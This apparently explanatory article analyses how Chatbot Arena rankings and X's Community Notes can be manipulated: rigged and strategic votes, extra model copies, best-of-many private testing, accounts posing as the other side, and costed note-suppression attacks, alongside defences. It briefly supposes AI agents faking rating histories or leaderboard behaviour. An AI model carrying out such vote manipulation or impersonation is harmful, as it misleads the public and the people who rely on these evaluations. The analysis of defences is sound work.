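Arena can also look for people who vote unusually. Huang and colleagues propose comparing each user's votes with those an ordinary user would probably cast, and flagging the least likely 1 per cent. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent. The attacker can avoid detection by following the published ranking in those matches, because ordinary people vote roughly that way. Arena could respond by publishing slightly false scores and watching for users whose votes match them too well. Adding more noise makes these users easier to detect but makes the published ranking less accurate.

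An attacker who rigs every match casts fewer harmless votes that could disguise the attack. But when Min and colleagues made about 20 per cent of the votes look normal, the test caught only 20 per cent of attackers, and the attack kept more than 85 per cent of its gain.

They also tried throwing out votes in which a model lost even though the current scores gave it more than a 70 per cent chance of winning. This cut the attack's gain from about ten places to six or seven. The filter would also discard honest votes, because honest voters sometimes prefer the weaker model. If a favourite wins 75 per cent of its matches against some opponent, the filter deletes the other 25 per cent and the favourite appears never to lose.

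### Arena's filters since 2025

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records how the site has tightened its checks on votes. In July 2025 Arena strengthened two filters. One limits how often the most common prompts can count, and removes about 10 per cent of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, which make up less than 4 per cent. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

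In January 2026 Chatbot Arena started applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings barely changed. This could mean that there was little manipulation or that the filters miss most of it. For instance, the word-count classifier works with ordinary questions about mathematics or coding, so a filter that looks for questions about identity wouldn't detect it.

Other changes affect who can vote and on what. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Previously, members of a Discord community could vote on each other's videos. A leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, also measures behaviour such as whether users download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. Faking this behaviour takes more work than clicking on an answer, but another AI agent could do it.

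Arena tells users on its help page that they can submit as many prompts and votes as they like, so any rate limits are presumably generous. A false vote that gets past the filters counts indefinitely, because the Bradley-Terry calculation gives old and new votes equal weight, and honest votes can only dilute its effect.

### Distorting the ranking with honest votes

Checks on voters can't stop an attack in which every vote is sincere. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested two such attacks in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

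In strategic prompting, the manipulator asks about subjects the target model is good at and votes for whichever answer is better. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th after researchers added matches in Hungarian. Arena could notice a surge in Hungarian prompts, but grouping prompts by other traits, such as whether they called for creativity or specialist knowledge, worked almost as well.

Strategic nomination means entering extra models in the contest. It works because a Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, a voting system in which candidates do well by beating many others. Suppose model B beats model A in 55 per cent of their matches. There are two more models, C and D, and the win rates are as follows:

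| | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 80% | 60% | 61.7% |
| Model B | 55% | 60% | 90% | 68.3% |

B ranks above A until someone enters two more copies of C, the model that A beats easily. A's average then rises to 69 per cent and B's falls to 65, so A moves ahead. People still prefer B's answers to A's in a direct comparison, and nobody has cast a false vote.

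| Method in the tests by Fleisig and colleagues | Largest rise | False votes needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting against the target's rivals | 20 places | Yes |
| Choosing prompts that suit the target | 15 places | No |
| Entering up to ten copies of a helpful model | 15 places | No |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places | No |

These are the best results for any model, and most models moved much less. Only nine rose more than ten places when the researchers combined copies with chosen prompts. The votes or prompts needed also grow roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On this small leaderboard, fewer than 2,000 votes against rivals could raise a model two or three places. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same gain there might take up to 100,000 votes.

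The natural defence is for Arena to sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight, so that adding a thousand questions in Hungarian would not increase their combined weight. But someone has to choose the groups, and a manipulator can look for a category of prompts that the groups don't separate.

To limit the effect of copies, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by the models that do best overall. In their test, this cut the largest possible rise in rank from 15 places to eight, though the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They took the idea from elections. Researchers studying two Pacific island countries that have used versions of the Borda count found that tactical voting and extra candidates were effective in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary version, and seemed far less effective in Nauru, where points fall steeply after first place.

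### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A company can also improve its score by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Part of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models scoring between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise, but someone who can choose among results benefits from that noise. Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 21 points. If a company entered 27 identical models with that margin of error, the best would on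 average score about 21 points too high.

The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues give two different results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. If 50 identical versions each get 3,000 votes, the luckiest should score about 14 points too high. With three points between ranks, that would still lift a model several ranks, but the advantage shrinks as new votes come in after the release.

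More of the gain may last if the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Choosing the higher-scoring one is partly legitimate, since voters may really prefer it. But a company that keeps choosing this way ends up with a model that suits Arena's voters, who may not want the same things as the company's customers.

Meta went further with Llama 4. It entered a version on Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters, and released a different version to the public. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also added the public version to the leaderboard.

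Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants an early score to confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also labels a score preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. Companies can still test several versions in private and withdraw the ones that do badly. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of about three versions at a time. Testing three identical versions instead of 27 would reduce the expected gain from luck from about 21 points to nine.

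### How Community Notes counts ratings

Volunteers on X write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. If a simple majority decided which notes appear, the larger or more active political side would control the outcome. X therefore shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This approach is called bridging.

The algorithm predicts each rating from four parts:

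predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

The rater intercept accounts for some people being more generous than others. The two factors represent viewpoint. If a rater and a note both have positive factors, or both negative, their product is positive and the algorithm predicts that the rater will like the note. The algorithm infers the factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without anyone being labeled as left or right. The note intercept is the approval that viewpoint and generosity can't explain, and it determines whether the note appears.

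To see how this works, count a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Suppose that the overall mean is 0.5, everyone is equally generous, raters on one side have a factor of +1 and those on the other −1, and a note needs an intercept of at least 0.4. A hundred raters with a factor of +1 all call a note helpful. To predict those ratings correctly, the algorithm needs

note intercept + note factor = 0.5.

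Many combinations of factor and intercept would fit. The algorithm chooses among them by penalising large values, and it penalises intercepts more heavily than factors. If the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the best solution is a factor of 0.42 and an intercept of only 0.08. The algorithm therefore attributes most of the approval to shared viewpoint, and the note stays hidden.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Shown? |
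|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful, all from one side | 0.08 | No |
| 1,000 helpful, all from one side | 0.08 | No |
| 100 helpful from one side, 20 not helpful from the other | 0.00 | No |
| 10 helpful from each side | 0.50 | Yes |

Community Notes can publish a note that has twenty favorable ratings from people on different sides, but not one that has a thousand from a single side. A campaign that sends its supporters to approve a note therefore achieves very little. On Arena, by contrast, every extra vote that passes the filters helps the model it favors.

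### Posing as the other side

The same arithmetic gives a few accounts a large effect if the algorithm places them on the opposite side. Adding approval from ten such accounts to the hundred one-sided ratings raises the intercept from 0.08 to 0.5. To be placed there, an account only has to rate other notes for a while as people on that side do. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that accounts can manipulate the algorithm this way, by feigning agreement across the political divide.

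Hiding a good note can be even easier. The note with ten helpful ratings from each side drops to an intercept of 0.38, just below the line, if three accounts posing as members of one side rate it "not helpful". At the earlier estimate of $3 a month per account and five cents per vote, the attack costs less than $20, even if each account first casts 50 ordinary ratings to establish a viewpoint. A note on a widely read post would attract more ratings, so hiding it would take more accounts.

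*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested suppression on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. Because the ratings were simulated, the researchers knew which notes were really helpful. Coordinated groups making up 5 to 20 per cent of raters could completely suppress the notes they targeted. The number of accounts needed depended on how polarised the other raters were and how strongly they favoured their own side. Other notes were largely unaffected, so someone checking the system's overall performance might not notice the suppression.

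The simulated raters' viewpoints fell on a single line, as the algorithm assumes, but real disagreements can be more complicated. Two people who disagree about taxes may share a view about vaccines, and the algorithm would then give too much weight to their agreement on a vaccine note.

X can't reliably identify infiltrators by looking for accounts whose ratings on a few notes don't fit their history, because honest users also sometimes approve of notes from the other side, and bridging depends on those ratings. Detection would have to use other traces, such as groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes.

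### Notes that stay hidden and notes written by AI

Bridging can also hide good notes when nobody is cheating. An accurate note on a deeply divisive subject may never win approval from both sides, and a note on an obscure post may not get enough ratings. There is no agreed count of the useful notes that X never shows. Producing one would require judging the notes' usefulness independently, because the ratings are in doubt.

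Since late 2025, X has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing a note once its support matches the level that was enough to publish earlier notes. Both approaches should get useful notes published sooner, but they could also let a bad note be published with fewer false ratings, unless the remaining checks are stricter.

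AI now writes many of the notes. X lets contributors build programs that propose notes automatically, and in February 2026 it added Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that X's model Grok drafts these and revises them in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported an 86 per cent increase in notes that were rated helpful and shown broadly on X. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note. People continued to do well on fast-moving or subtle topics. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had predicted this division of labour, because a person may know about a breaking story or a niche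 subject before information about it reaches a model.

If the number of notes doubled and volunteers spent no more time rating them, each note would get half as many ratings, and a manipulator would need about half as many accounts to change its outcome. AI note writers could therefore make Community Notes both more useful and easier to manipulate. No study has yet measured whether this has happened. The risk would be greater if AI agents also posed as raters, since they could build a believable rating history on each side with almost no human labour.

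### Limiting influence by past accuracy

Both systems give a rater influence before there is evidence that the person's ratings are any good. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, designed an alternative for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a person will like. In their design, every new rater starts with very little influence and has to earn more.

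Suppose the system predicts a 50 per cent chance that Maria will like a film. A new rater's opinion would raise that to 90 per cent, but the limiter allows only a small rise, perhaps to 52. If Maria watches the film and likes it, the rater gains influence for having improved the prediction; if she doesn't like it, the rater loses some. Resnick and Sami compare this to the gains and losses of traders in a prediction market in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

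A manipulator can still behave well for a while and then cheat. But the account must first improve other people's predictions to gain enough influence to make one much worse, and cheating uses up that influence. On Community Notes, by contrast, an account can establish a false viewpoint by copying one side's ratings, without helping anyone.

Starting everyone with little influence means ignoring much of what honest newcomers know. Suppose a simplified system must withstand 1,000 fake raters. It gives each newcomer a thousandth of full influence, so all the fakes together start with no more influence than one trusted rater. If each accurate rating doubles a person's influence, an honest newcomer needs ten accurate ratings to reach full influence. To withstand a million fakes, the system must start newcomers at a millionth, and they need 20 accurate ratings.

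The number of ratings partly wasted therefore grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of fakes. According to a summary published by IGERT, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender system able to withstand *n* fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log *n* of information from each genuine one. Losing ten ratings from each person may matter little on a film site where people rate hundreds of films, but on a site where most people rate three things and leave, the system would discard nearly everyone's ratings.

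The influence limiter also needs something to check ratings against. Maria eventually watches the film, but no similar test follows a vote on two chatbot answers. Arena could reward voters who agree with the later consensus, but that would penalise people with unusual needs and let an attacker earn influence by copying the published ranking. Checking is easier when Arena users vote on code, since the site could run the program and see whether it works. Community Notes could check some factual notes against later evidence, such as an official election result, though by then most people would already have seen the post.
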